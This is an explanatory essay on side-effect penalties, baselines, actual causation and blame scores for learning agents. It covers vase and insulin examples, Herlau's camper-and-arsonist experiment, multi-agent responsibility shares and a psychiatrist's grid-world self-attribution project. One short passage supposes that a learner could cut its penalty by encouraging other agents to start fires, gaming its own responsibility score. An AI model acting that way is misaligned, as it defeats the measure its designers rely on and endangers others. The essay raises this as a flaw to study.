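The stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that step alone. Once the robot has lifted the vase, the baseline for the next step includes a safe vase, so the robot gains nothing by putting it back. But in its simplest form, this baseline misses delayed harm. The vase is still whole immediately after the robot puts it back, so the robot receives no penalty. When the vase breaks five steps later, the robot is doing nothing, which matches the baseline, so it again receives no penalty. Wilkins and Stathis's one-step comparison also misses delayed harm.

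Krakovna and colleagues solved this problem with forecasts. At each step, the program predicts what will happen if the agent takes the action and then does nothing, and what will happen if it does nothing from now on. The vase breaks in the first forecast and not in the second, so the robot immediately loses 13 points for putting it back. It loses 15 for lifting the vase, but it can't recover those points by breaking the vase later. Agents with this baseline did well with both the sushi and the vase, though their forecasts came from a perfect model of a very small world.

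Assuming that the agent will do nothing more can also penalize it for harm it was going to prevent. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, discuss a robot that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The forecast assumes that the robot stops after opening the door, so the robot is penalized for the broken vase as soon as the door opens, and closing the door afterwards doesn't reduce the penalty. Lindner and colleagues suggest that forecasts could instead assume the agent will follow its actual policy, so that a robot that was going to close the door would not be penalized for opening it.

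They also think a good baseline should let an agent undo some of its effects and stop it from undoing others. The robot opens the door only to get to the shops, so it should be free to close it afterwards. But it should leave the vase intact, because it lifted the vase off the belt to keep it from breaking. Neither the never-acted baseline nor the stepwise one makes this distinction. Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal graph of the task to identify the consequences of reaching the goal, and protecting only those. They don't know how to extend the idea to tasks that have no definite end.

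### When doing nothing is the harm

Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that the stepwise baseline fails for a driver on a winding road, where doing nothing makes the car crash. Because the baseline already includes a crash, the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car or for letting go of the wheel. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses this baseline partly because it "ensures that not acting incurs zero penalty". That property is sensible for a robot crossing a room full of vases, but dangerous for a driver or a carer.

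For example, a care robot might have to give a patient insulin at eight o'clock. The patient's health would end up at 0 if the injection were on time, −4 if it were late, and −10 if it never came.

| What the robot does | Patient's health | Compared with doing nothing | Compared with the average action | Compared with injecting on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injects on time | 0 | +10 | +4.7 | 0 |
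| Injects late | −4 | +6 | +0.7 | −4 |
| Never injects | −10 | 0 | −5.3 | −10 |

All three comparisons rank the actions in the same order. Chen and colleagues point out that switching from one average to another shifts every action's score by the same amount. The same is true of any other fixed comparison. (The vase penalties could change the order because they applied to any difference from the baseline, even an improvement.) A robot could therefore use any of the three to pick the best action. To decide whether it did harm, it also needs to know where zero is, and the late injection counts as harm only in the last column.

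The facts about insulin don't give us a reason to use the last column. Richens and colleagues illustrate this with golf clubs. If Alice decides not to give Bob the clubs, he is worse off than he would have been with them, but most people would say that she failed to benefit him rather than harmed him. If Alice is a shop assistant and Bob has already paid for the clubs, she does harm him by not handing them over. The physical facts are the same, since in both cases Bob has clubs if and only if Alice gives them to him. If the clubs are worth 1 to Bob, the harm of withholding them under the paper's formula is 0 when the default is keeping the clubs, and 1 when the default is handing them over. Comparing with the average of the two actions gives a harm of 0.5 in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them.

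Richens and colleagues leave the choice of default to whoever asks the question and offer no general method for making it. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) defines harm using a default level of well-being instead of a default action, but its verdicts also depend on which default is chosen. Two stories with identical causes and outcomes can therefore get different verdicts, and the paper accepts that reasonable people may disagree about the right default, for instance in a case of euthanasia.

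Wilkins and Stathis have an answer to the bomb example. Corcoll and Vicente argued in an earlier paper that doing nothing still has an effect. Wilkins and Stathis call this a conceptual oversight and say that if something happens while the agent does nothing, the environment caused it. This works well for identifying the changes that the agent's own movements produced, and a robot needs to know those to control its arm. But it also attributes the patient's collapse to the environment, and a care robot that learned only from its own effects would never learn to go to the patient.

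The null action isn't always obvious. Wilkins and Stathis suggest the action that uses the least energy. For a car travelling at 19 mph, doing nothing could reasonably mean holding its speed, coasting or braking to a stop, and the choice may determine whether the baseline includes a crash.

The usual remedy is to compare the agent's effects with those of acting properly instead of doing nothing. For the car, Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road as the baseline, though they admit that this kind of baseline is hard to define for all tasks. Lindner and colleagues suggest a policy that experts know to be safe, but warn that designing one takes time and isn't always feasible. Medicine already has standards of care, and Richens and colleagues propose measuring a negligent decision against them. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets designers either name the reference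 action or take it from an existing policy.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes another option, proposed by Kosoy, which is to compare the agent with one that always hands control to a human. This would work for the driver, because somebody would be steering in the baseline, and nobody would have to list a driver's duties in advance. But it would also excuse the agent for every failing it shares with people. Exponent's engineers thought a human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian at 5th and Market too, so by this standard the robotaxi did her no harm until it started dragging her.

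Once a baseline contains a duty, the people who would have to pay for the harm have a reason to set the duty low. A care company could decide after a patient's collapse that injections had only been due by noon. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which prices the risk of an AI agent's actions, writes the null action into the contract so that the operator can't choose a more convenient one after seeing the price. Stronger penalties can't replace settling the duty first. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts the strength of a side-effect penalty while the agent is running, to limit how often the agent goes too far, but if a missed injection counts as zero harm, the penalty for it stays zero at any strength.

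The care robot could keep both records. Its late injection left the patient 6 points better off than no injection would have, which is a reason to keep the robot. It also left the patient 4 points worse off than an on-time injection would have, which is a reason to change the robot's schedule.

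## A learner that is punished only for fires it caused

The care robot's two records each compare the patient's health with one alternative course of events. Such a comparison fails when something else would have done the same harm anyway. Herlau (2022), in *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation*, built a learning program for such a case. A camper in a dry forest gets 10 points for camping at a safe site. An unsafe site is easier to reach and gets him 20, but a campfire there burns the forest down, which loses him 100. An arsonist will burn the forest down whatever the camper does.

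| What the camper does | Points for camping | Cost of the fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't camp | 0 | −100 | −100 |
| Camps safely | 10 | −100 | −90 |
| Camps unsafely | 20 | −100 | −80 |

A program that maximises its reward will therefore camp unsafely. None of the usual baselines would prevent this. The forest burns whether the camper does nothing, acts at random or camps where he should, so his measured effect on the forest is zero against each baseline.

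Unsafe camping earns more than safe camping only while the arsonist is nearly certain to strike. If he strikes with probability *q*, safe camping earns 10 − 100*q* on average, which is more than −80 whenever *q* is below 0.9. But the program could keep camping unsafely even after the police arrest him. Unsafe camping would still earn −80, which matches the program's estimate, so there would be no prediction error to learn from. To discover that its own camping is now the sole cause of the fires, the program would have to try safe camping again. Its estimate for safe camping is still −90, although safe camping would now earn 10.

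### Two fires and no culprit

The forest would have burned without the camper's fire, so by the simplest test of causation he didn't cause the loss. But if both men lit fires, the arsonist didn't cause it either by the same test, since the camper's fire would have been enough. Neither man then counts as a cause, even though the forest burned down. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and the 11–0 election was another example.

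Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a definition of actual cause that copes with such cases. It starts from a structural causal model, which is a list of variables with an equation for each one, showing how its value depends on the others. The forest needs three. *A* is the camper's action (0 for not camping, 1 for safe, 2 for unsafe), *P* is 1 if the arsonist lights a fire and 0 if he doesn't, and *F* is 1 if the forest burns. The equation for the forest is

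*F* = 1 if *A* = 2 or *P* = 1, and otherwise *F* = 0.

Factors outside the model, such as the two men's intentions, determine *A* and *P*. To find what would have happened if the camper had acted differently, we replace his variable with a fixed value and solve the equations again. Setting *A* to 1 while *P* stays at 1 still gives *F* = 1, so by the simple test he did not cause the fire.

In the version of the definition that Herlau uses, an action is an actual cause of an event if it meets four conditions:

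- The action and the event both happened.
- There is some setting of the other variables, called a contingency, under which a different action would have prevented the event.
- Under the same contingency, the original action still produces the event.
- The cause has no superfluous parts. (Lighting a fire and sneezing is not a cause if lighting the fire was enough.)

In the contingency where the arsonist does nothing (*P* held at 0), the forest burns if the camper chooses the unsafe site and survives if he chooses the safe one, so his fire is an actual cause. The arsonist's fire is also an actual cause, by the same reasoning with the camper held at the safe site.

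The third condition clears a camper who chose the safe site. If we hold the arsonist inactive and keep the camper at home, the forest survives, so the second condition alone would make safe camping a cause of the fire. But with the arsonist inactive, safe camping doesn't burn anything either, so the third condition isn't met.

Halpern later changed the definition so that a contingency can only hold variables at the values they actually had. Herlau calls the practical differences between versions "minute", but they matter in his own example. If the arsonist did light his fire, the later version doesn't allow a contingency in which he didn't, so changing the camper's action alone can't save the forest. Only the two fires together count as a cause. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, use this later version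 and call each member of such a pair "part of a cause". A program that searched only for single actions would again find that the camper was not a cause.

### Blame as lost time

Finding the actual causes isn't enough to train the learner, because the arsonist's fire is one of them and the learner can't do anything about it. Herlau therefore scores each cause by how much the learner's action hastened it:

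blame = 1 − expected time to the event after the action / longest expected time the agent could have secured

If a careless act leaves the forest with an expected 5 steps before a campfire destroys it, and the best available act would have left 20, the blame is 1 − 5/20, or 0.75.

Herlau uses time because probability is misleading here. If even a safe campfire would burn the forest down eventually, the probability of a fire is 1 either way, yet the unsafe camper deserves blame for bringing it forward. Probability also makes the learner seem able to control the arsonist. A learner that burns the forest on its first step will never see the arsonist do it, so in its records unsafe camping will appear to prevent arson.

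The formula also has to work when the result of a bad act is delayed. The program keeps a record of the longest time the agent could have secured. At each step it subtracts 1 from that record, unless the best action now available would secure more time, in which case it records that time instead. The table traces this record for a camper who drops a match in dry grass.

| Step | What happens | Expected time to the fire | Longest time on record | Blame |
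|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | He drops the match | 5 | 20 | 0.75 |
| 1 | He can do nothing to slow the fire | 4 | 19 | 0.79 |
| 2 | There is still nothing he can do | 3 | 18 | 0.83 |
| 2, if he finds water | He soaks the ground | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 2, if he finds water | He ignores it | 3 | 30 | 0.90 |

At step 1 the camper is doing the best he can, so without the record his blame would fall to 1 − 4/4, or zero, a moment after he dropped the match. With the record, he stays to blame until he makes the forest safe again. Herlau wanted blame to reset at that point because it shouldn't keep piling up over a lifetime. A driver who is usually reckless but has an accident while driving carefully should not be to blame for that accident.

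Since the formula compares each action with the one that would have delayed the event most, an agent can also be to blame for a fire someone else started. If the camper could have delayed the arson from 10 steps to 100 by phoning a ranger but didn't, his blame for it is 1 − 10/100, or 0.9. This goes beyond Herlau's stated principle that an agent is to blame only for events it causes. The extension is useful for the care robot, because skipping an injection counts as no harm against a do-nothing baseline. Herlau's camper has no phone, however, so the experiment doesn't test this extension.

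### What the camper learned

At each step of the simulation, the arsonist has a 10 per cent chance of setting the forest alight. Herlau compared his program with Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error how much reward each action leads to. His program learns in the same way, except that when the forest burns, it multiplies the penalty for the fire by the highest blame score among the fire's actual causes. He trained each program from scratch 50 times and tested each trained version on 100 episodes.

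Herlau also varied *p*<sub>A</sub>, which sets how reliably actions work. The paper defines it as the probability that an action has no effect, which can't be right. At *p*<sub>A</sub> = 1 no action would ever work, nobody would camp and both programs would score −100, but he reports scores of about −90 and −80. The results make sense only if *p*<sub>A</sub> is the probability that an action does work. In the noisy condition *p*<sub>A</sub> is 0.7, so actions fail 30% of the time.

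| | Actions always work | Actions work 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Average return, Herlau's program | −90.01 | −90.64 |
| Average return, Q-learning | −80.00 | −82.29 |
| Estimated blame for the unsafe campfire | 0.989 | 0.741 |
| Estimated blame for the arsonist's fire | 0.002 | 0.016 |

Herlau's program learned to camp safely because the blame scores made unsafe camping worth less in training. When actions always work, unsafe camping is worth about 20 − 98.9, or −78.9, and safe camping about 10 − 0.2, or 9.8. Q-learning subtracts the full 100 for the fire in both cases and learns to camp unsafely.

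The forest burned down either way, so the better-behaved program gave up 10 points and saved no trees, which someone who cares only about consequences could call a waste. But it learned a habit that will protect the forest once the arsonist is gone. The Q-learner would have to discover that habit by experiment.

Blame for the unsafe campfire is lower in the noisy condition, probably because an attempt that may fail brings the fire forward by less on average. This is an odd way to judge a fire that did break out, since the attempt that started it succeeded. Under the formula, blame depends on what an action was likely to do, so a clumsy camper gets less blame than a competent one for causing the same fire.

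The experiment is also an easier test of the Halpern-Pearl definition than the story suggests. The first fire ends the episode, so when the learner burns the forest, the arsonist has usually not set a fire yet. *P* is then 0 in the causal model, and the simplest test would be enough to identify the learner as the cause. The contingency in which the arsonist does nothing is necessary only if both fires start in the same step.

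The near-zero blame for arson also relies on a guess. After the learner has burned the forest, the program can't observe when the arsonist would have come, so it assumes an average wait of 10 steps, which happens to match an arsonist with a 10 per cent chance of striking at each step. Herlau reports that other values worked too, but under the formula a very long wait would probably produce the wrong blame. If the program assumed 100 steps, it would treat burning the forest as a very effective way to keep the arsonist away, and a learner that camped safely would get a blame of about 0.9 for not burning it.

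### Shares, beliefs and costs

Herlau's learner receives the full penalty for any fire it is fully to blame for, however many other people lit fires. An alternative is to penalize it in proportion to its share of the responsibility, using Chockler and Halpern's measure. Each voter's share was 1/6 in the 11–0 election and would be 1/501 if the vote were 1,001–0. If the camper and the arsonist both light fires, removing either man's fire would make the other's decisive, so each man's responsibility is 1/2.

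Sharing the penalty this way works badly when many others also start fires. With one arsonist, unsafe camping is worth 20 − 50 = −30, so the learner still prefers the safe site. With ten arsonists, the learner's responsibility falls to 1/11, and unsafe camping is worth 20 − 9.1 = 10.9, which beats the 10 points for camping safely. Every camper there could reason the same way, and a learner could reduce its penalty by encouraging others to start fires. In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Triantafyllou and Singla (2022) argue that a measure of responsibility has to account for an agent's ability to manipulate its own score.

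Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of blame, in which a burdensome alternative counts as an excuse, uses the probabilities from before the agent acted:

blameworthiness = added probability of the harm × (*N* − extra cost of the alternative) / *N*

*N* must be larger than the cost of any available action, and the larger it is, the less an action's cost reduces the blame for not taking it. In their example of an extreme cost, Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Bob's inaction made all the difference to whether Tom died, but if *N* is close to the cost of Bob's life, his blameworthiness is close to zero.

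The safe site leaves the camper 10 points worse off than the unsafe one. If he thinks the arsonist has a 30 per cent chance of striking, camping unsafely raises the probability of a fire from 0.3 to 1, an increase of 0.7. With *N* at 50, his blameworthiness is 0.7 × 40/50, or 0.56. But if he is certain that the arsonist will strike, his campfire adds nothing to the probability, and his blameworthiness is zero. So the definition gives the same answer as the simplest test in the case Herlau set out to fix.

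The formula doesn't specify whose probabilities to use, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner don't think they should always be the agent's own. A man who drives after several beers may sincerely believe that he won't hit anybody, and a doctor who was too lazy to read a drug's warnings may sincerely believe that it is harmless. In both cases, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use the probabilities that the person should have had. On this view, a camper would still be to blame if he convinced himself that an arsonist was coming because it gave him an excuse to take the easier site.

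Sometimes, though, everybody's excuse is justified. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe fishermen who all overfish until the stock collapses. Each was right to expect that the others would overfish and that holding back would therefore make almost no difference, so each is barely to blame. Their individual blame can add up to much less than the full blame for the collapse. But if we treat the fishermen as a single agent, their blameworthiness is close to 1, because together they could easily have fished less. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that Chockler and Halpern's measure could help divide this group blame among the members, but they leave the details to further research.

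### When several programs learn together

The arsonist in Herlau's forest does not learn, but when several programs learn at once, each needs a measure of how much its own behaviour contributed to a shared accident. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) works through a collision between two driverless cars at a snowy junction. The cars crash unless at least one stops. One has good grip and stops 80 per cent of the time if it brakes, while the other has poor grip and stops 40 per cent of the time. In the example, neither car brakes and they collide.

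| Which cars fail to brake | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.12 |
| Only the car with good grip | 0.6 |
| Only the car with poor grip | 0.2 |
| Both | 1 |

Mu and Najib divide the responsibility using the Shapley value, a method from game theory. It adds the agents' actual choices one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each agent the average difference that its choice makes. If the car with good grip comes first, its failure to brake raises the probability of a crash from 0.12 to 0.6, a difference of 0.48. If it comes second, it raises the probability from 0.2 to 1, a difference of 0.8, so the average is 0.64. For the car with poor grip, the differences are 0.08 and 0.4, which average 0.24. The car with good grip bears more of the responsibility because its braking would have been more likely to prevent the crash.

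The two shares add up to 0.88. The remaining 0.12 is the probability that both cars would have braked and slid into each other anyway, so it is attributed to the ice. This is a neat way to separate self-caused from environment-caused harm when the evidence is probabilistic, but the answer depends on who counts as an agent. In the forest, the camper and the arsonist would each get a share of 1/2, because both could have chosen not to light a fire. If we replace the arsonist with lightning that is certain to strike, the fire becomes unavoidable and the camper's share drops to zero, although he has done the same thing.

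Mu and Najib also let agents weigh their responsibility against their reward when choosing actions. Their numerical example seems to contain a mistake, since it gives both cars zero responsibility when neither brakes. They leave using these shares of responsibility in learning to future work.

*CARGO* (Teng, Li and Huang, 2026) uses responsibility to train several learners in a simulation of cars merging onto a motorway. During training, the program predicts how each possible action by a car would affect the risk to that car and to others, concentrating on the worst outcomes. A car's responsibility is the risk that its action added compared with a safer way of driving. The program counts only increases in risk, so a car can't make up for endangering one neighbour by protecting another. Cars with more responsibility then have to make larger reductions in risk, up to a limit on how far their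 behaviour can change in one update.

In dense traffic, CARGO's rate of successful merges was 66 per cent higher, and its crash rate 56 per cent lower, than that of the best competing method on each measure. The system also rewards cars for helping one another and checks every update against safety limits, so these figures don't show how much the responsibility scores contributed.

CARGO compares a car's driving with a safer version of that car's usual behaviour, so a car that takes risks more often can be assigned less responsibility. Suppose a car can either force its way into a gap, at a risk of 1, or wait, at a risk of 0. One car forces its way in half the time and another does so 95 per cent of the time. A setting determines how strongly the comparison favours low-risk actions. If it is 1, the first car's average responsibility is 0.37 and the second's is only 0.12. If it is 5, the scores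 are 0.50 and 0.84, so the second car is correctly assigned more responsibility. The average-action baseline had the same weakness, but in CARGO designers can correct it by choosing a high enough setting.

*Who Bears the Burden?* (Cao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses "responsibility" in a different sense, to mean each agent's share of a common penalty. Its method, LiRA, gives all the robots in a group a common penalty for breaking a shared limit and learns how to divide it so that the group does best overall. In the paper's example, two delivery robots meet in a narrow corridor, one of them carrying an urgent package. The other robot would receive more of the penalty for a collision, and so learn to give way, because it loses less by waiting. Across four simulated tasks, LiRA improved average welfare by up to 29 per cent over the alternatives that Cao and colleagues tried.

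This is a sensible way to prevent collisions, but the shares don't show who caused one. If the urgent robot drove carelessly into the other, the other would still receive most of the penalty. Similarly, *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* (2026) describes a way to learn how agents divide the work of staying safe from recordings of their behaviour. A program trained on roads where cyclists always get out of the way might well assign most of the responsibility to cyclists. An agent that treated either kind of share as showing who caused a harm could blame itself for harm it did not cause.

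### Who draws the diagram

Herlau gives his learner the causal model. The learner has to find out which variables it can influence, but it starts out knowing that unsafe campfires and arsonists burn forests, and how to recognise both in what it observes. A robot that hears a crash behind it usually lacks this kind of knowledge about what could have caused the crash.

Small changes to the model can also change who counts as a cause and how responsible they are. In an example that Chockler and Halpern discuss, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. If the model records only who threw and whether the bottle broke, both children are causes, with a responsibility of 1/2 each. If it also records whose rock hit the bottle, Billy is no longer a cause and Suzy's responsibility rises to 1. Her responsibility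 falls back to 1/2 if we rule out situations in which Billy throws and misses, because he never does. Herlau's model resembles the simpler one, since it has no variable for whose fire reached the trees.

One remedy is to build the model from records that the agents can't alter afterwards. *AUDITA* (2026) describes a system that does this for groups of autonomous agents, using their messages to one another. Before it compares alternatives, the system discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome, which would rule out Billy's rock. It also includes variables for messages that somebody had a duty to send and didn't, such as an order to halt, though somebody still has to decide what the duties were. The calculations are hard in general, so *AUDITA* restricts them to a slice of the incident and measures how wide the slice can be before an exact answer takes too long. Herlau's forest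 has too few variables for this problem to arise.

Even with a perfect model, finding an actual cause doesn't establish fault. The camper and the arsonist are both causes of the fire, with equal responsibility, but their intentions differ. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, a person intends an outcome, roughly, if he would have acted differently had his action not affected it. The arsonist would have no reason to light a fire that couldn't spread. The camper would choose the easier site anyway, so the forest burning is a side effect of what he wanted. Herlau acknowledges that his principle is not a sufficient account of morality and leaves intention for later work.

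His formula has particular trouble with blameless drivers like the one who killed the child. Suppose a careful driver can expect to kill somebody once in a million trips, and that if he kept his lorry in the depot, the expected wait for a death would be as long as 100 million trips. His blame is 1 − 1/100, or 0.99. A drunk driver who can expect to kill somebody once in a thousand trips scores 0.99999. The scores are so close because the formula measures how much sooner the death comes, and both drivers bring it forward enormously. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, if leaving the lorry at home would be an equal sacrifice for both men, the drunk driver is about a thousand times as blameworthy, because each of his trips adds about a thousand times as much risk.

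## A grid-world attempt to separate the agent's own hazards from the world's

Herlau's learner started with a causal model of its forest, whereas the Reflective-Ethical Engine (REE) is a project to build an agent that learns from experience which harms it caused. The project is unreviewed. Its developer, Daniel Golden, says in *What if harm avoidance were structural rather than learned?* that he is a consultant psychiatrist, not a machine-learning researcher, and has worked on REE alone since about 2021. The forum LessWrong automatically rejected that post under a rule against text written with a language model's help. REE's broader claims about minds and ethics call for caution, but Golden publishes both his failures and successes, often with the pass marks he set in advance, and his records describe a difficulty that any agent of this kind would face.

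### A cost that stays where the harm happened

Moral residue is Golden's term for a lasting penalty that harm adds to an agent's future choices. According to REE (2026), even correct choices leave some residue, so the agent can't get rid of its responsibility by choosing well. Williams thought much the same about the lorry driver.

REE's *Residue Geometry* describes residue as a kind of map. The agent represents each situation as a list of numbers, and situations with similar numbers lie close together. After a harm, the program adds a penalty to the situations around it, and the agent takes that penalty into account when it compares plans. Suppose each step carries a penalty of 1, and the agent chooses a 4-step route over a 6-step one. If it then causes a harm that leaves a residue of 3 on the shorter route, that route's total penalty is 7 from then on, and the agent switches to the longer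 one.

Golden chose a map because he expected an agent to trade a single overall penalty against reward and optimise it away. An agent can also trade a map's penalties against reward, and it would still take the first route if that led to an extra reward of 10. The clearer advantage of a map is that its penalties stay local. The program that stopped driving after one unavoidable death had lowered the value of every delivery run, whereas an agent with a residue map would mainly avoid situations like the one in which the child died.

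In REE's *SD-003 Self-Attribution Experiment Design* (2026), Golden explains that the agent must separate its own harms from the world's because otherwise residue builds up whether or not the agent's policy was responsible. This matters more in REE than in most designs because its rules forbid erasing residue, so any residue from harm the agent didn't cause is permanent. If an agent on a grid of 100 cells suffered 500 random accidents and recorded them all, each cell would end up with residue from about five accidents, and the one place where the agent did something harmful would hardly stand out.

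### The step and the hazard

REE's *Documentation Refactoring Changelog* (2026) describes a simulated grid in which Golden tests the agent. The agent contaminates some cells by visiting them, which makes them hazardous. The environment places other hazards, which drift. Stepping onto either kind of hazard hurts the agent, and nothing else in this world can be hurt. The simulator labels each harmful step according to whether the agent or the environment made the hazard, so Golden has correct answers to check against.

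REE's first method, much like Wilkins and Stathis's, compared the predicted results of the agent's actual step with those of an alternative, such as staying put. Golden noticed a problem with this before running his main experiments. Suppose the agent steps onto a cell it contaminated last week and loses 1 point of health, and later steps onto a hazard that drifted into its path and loses another point. The comparison gives the same result for both harms, because the agent would have avoided either one by staying put. To find out whether the agent made the hazard, we have to keep the present step fixed and vary what the agent did earlier.

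| | If the agent had stayed put | If it had made the same step but never visited the cell before |
|---|---|---|
| **Cell that the agent contaminated** | No harm | No harm |
| **Cell where the environment placed a hazard** | No harm | The same harm |

The agent caused both harms, since its step made a difference to each. A man who steps on a rake hurts himself whether he or his neighbour left it on the lawn. In either case he can learn to look where he is going, but if he left the rake there himself, he can also learn not to leave rakes lying around. Golden's labels identify the cases where this second lesson applies. An agent that ignored every "environment-caused" harm would never learn to avoid hazards it didn't create.

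Comparing a step with staying put does work earlier, when the agent first contaminates the cell. Staying put would have left the cell clean, so the comparison would have shown that the agent made the hazard. The agent would then need to remember this until somebody got hurt. Golden did not address which past actions had created the contamination, leaving that question for later versions.

### Foresight as a substitute

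In the meantime, Golden used a network's predictions of harm to tell the two kinds apart. The agent's observations included a 5-by-5 patch showing how contaminated the nearby cells were, but they didn't show the environment's hazards as clearly. A trained network should therefore predict more harm before the agent steps onto its own contamination than before it steps onto one of the environment's hazards. Golden called the difference between the two average predictions the calibration gap, and it had to be above 0.05 to pass. Average predictions of 0.40 for contamination and 0.35 for the environment's hazards would give a gap of exactly 0.05, which would fail.

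The gap depends on what the agent can see, which is a poor guide to what it caused. If Golden had made the environment's hazards equally visible, the gap should have disappeared, even though the agent still would not have caused those hazards.

He planned to train the agent for 200 episodes, test it for 50, and compare it with an untrained one. The untrained agent's gap only had to be within 0.1 of zero, which was so loose that a trained agent with a gap of 0.06 would have passed even if the untrained agent's gap was 0.08.

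The trained agent failed to separate its own hazards from the world's. REE's *TPJ Agency-Detection Comparator (MECH-095)* (2026) reports that its best calibration gap was 0.027, in a world with many hazards. REE's *V2 → V3 Transition Roadmap* (2026) reports −0.004 across all runs, no better than the untrained agent.

Golden offers two explanations for the failure. The first is that he used the wrong part of the agent to predict harm, one that mainly learned how movements change what the agent senses. The second is that the agent represented its body and its surroundings with the same numbers. Every step changes the agent's position, and this large change could hide the small change caused by contamination. The second explanation may not account for the failure he reported, because it concerns subtracting one predicted state from another, while the planned calibration gap used predictions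 of harm.

The next experiment tested whether better attribution would improve what the agent recorded. Golden planned three conditions. In the first, the agent would record residue after every harm. In the second, it would record residue only if it had predicted harm above a threshold of 0.3. In the third, it would use the simulator's answer key, which no real agent would have.

The main measure was the false-attribution rate, the share of recorded harms that the simulator labelled as caused by the environment. The table uses invented numbers for an agent that suffers 40 harms from its own contamination and 60 from the environment's hazards. The last row adds an agent that records almost no harms.

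| What the agent records | Own harms recorded | Environment's harms recorded | False-attribution rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All harm | 40 of 40 | 60 of 60 | 60/100 = 0.6 |
| Foreseeable harm | 30 of 40 | 20 of 60 | 20/50 = 0.4 |
| Harm labelled as its own | 40 of 40 | 0 of 60 | 0 |
| One harm in its whole life | 1 of 40 | 0 of 60 | 0 |

The last agent had a false-attribution rate of zero, but it recorded almost none of the harm it caused. Golden planned to measure the share of its own harms that the agent recorded, but he didn't make it a condition for passing. To pass, the agent only had to lower the false-attribution rate without suffering over 5 per cent more harm than the agent that recorded everything. It failed this test too, and Golden blamed the same mixed representation.

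He also noted that if the answer key didn't help the agent much, attribution might not matter much for avoiding harm. A result from April 2026 makes this plausible for small worlds. A stripped-down agent, with no machinery for weighing goals or committing to plans, learned from raw harm and reward signals to avoid hazards, and collected about 4.5 times as much reward as an agent moving at random. An agent can learn to avoid contaminated ground without knowing who contaminated it. It would need that knowledge to stop contaminating ground that others walk on, but Golden's world has no others yet.

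### One event, 156 events, two events

For the third version of REE, Golden gave the agent separate representations of its body and the world, and predicted a calibration gap of 0.15 to 0.30. He reasoned that the environment's hazard is already there when the agent arrives, so stepping onto it changes the world less than contaminating a cell does. But he confused making a hazard with stepping onto one, since the harms labelled agent-caused also come from existing hazards, in cells the agent contaminated on earlier visits.

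An early test of this version gave an attribution gap of 0.035. REE's roadmap lists the result as a pass, although the roadmap's minimum for the redesigned experiment was 0.05. The test may have used a different measure.

Golden then separated harm from the rest of the world in the agent's representation and trained a model to predict how the agent's actions would change the harm signal. REE's *ARC-033* (2026) reports that the model accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in that signal. But the signal changed slowly, with a correlation of about 0.9 from one step to the next, so a prediction based on the present value alone, without the agent's action, would account for about 0.9², or 81 per cent. The agent failed the attribution test in the same experiment, but Golden didn't count that failure against the model because he hadn't finished connecting the parts of the attribution system.

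By 18 April 2026, Golden had recorded 28 failures of the method that compared two predictions, and it had not passed since he gave harm its own representation. REE's *Self-Attribution Per Reafferent Stream* (2026) uses one experiment to show why the results were hard to interpret. Golden ran it three times, from different random starting points, and the agent's own contamination harmed it once in one run, 156 times in another and twice in the third.

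One or two events are too few to measure an average difference reliably. If individual readings typically vary by 0.2, the average of 156 readings will typically be off by 0.2/√156, or about 0.016, which is small enough to detect a gap of 0.05. With two readings the typical error is 0.14, and with one it is 0.2, both larger than the gap. So only one of the three runs had enough events to give a usable result.

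Golden made the problem worse by averaging the difference between the two predictions over every step. Suppose each run lasts 10,000 steps and the method works perfectly, giving a difference of 0.5 at every self-caused harm and zero elsewhere. The average is 0.0078 in a run with 156 such harms and 0.0001 in a run with two. The scores differ by a factor of 78 even though the method works equally well in both runs.

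A learning agent will often have this problem, because the better it gets at avoiding its own hazards, the fewer examples it provides of being harmed by them. To address this, Golden judged the method only on steps where the agent was approaching harm and, if the existing data proved too sparse, guaranteed each run a minimum number of self-caused harms. He also added an option to schedule hazards from outside. These changes are sensible, but the need for them means the 28 failures are weaker evidence against the old method than they look, since some of the tests had little chance of detecting success.

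### One prediction instead of two

Golden replaced the method anyway, with a comparator like the one in Frith's theory. It makes a single prediction from the action the agent actually took and attributes the change to the agent if the residual is small. Golden thought this was closer to biology and cited the force-matching experiment of Shergill and colleagues, though he acknowledged that nobody had directly shown that the same mechanism works for pain.

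With this change, he abandoned the question he had started with. Six days earlier, in REE's *Deriving Ethical Agency from Necessary Comparators* (2026), he had written that an ethical agent must be able to ask, "Did I cause this, or would it have happened without me?" He said that answering it requires, at minimum, comparing two predictions. A single prediction doesn't show what would have happened without the agent.

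The new comparator doesn't solve the problem of the two hazards either, and it makes the same two mistakes the old foresight test would have made. If the agent knowingly steps onto a hazard that the environment placed in plain view, it predicts the harm, so the residual is small and the comparator classifies the harm as self-caused, although the simulator labels it world-caused. The first time the agent steps onto its own contamination, before it has learned that contamination is harmful, the residual is large and the comparator classifies the harm as world-caused.

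### Which changes leave residue

An agent that is supposed to record its own harms should add residue when the comparator reports that it caused one. The page on the comparator, which Golden named after the temporoparietal junction, a brain region linked to the sense of agency, has the opposite rule. It converts the mismatch between the predicted and observed state of the agent's body into an agency signal:

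agency signal = exp(−λ × mismatch²)

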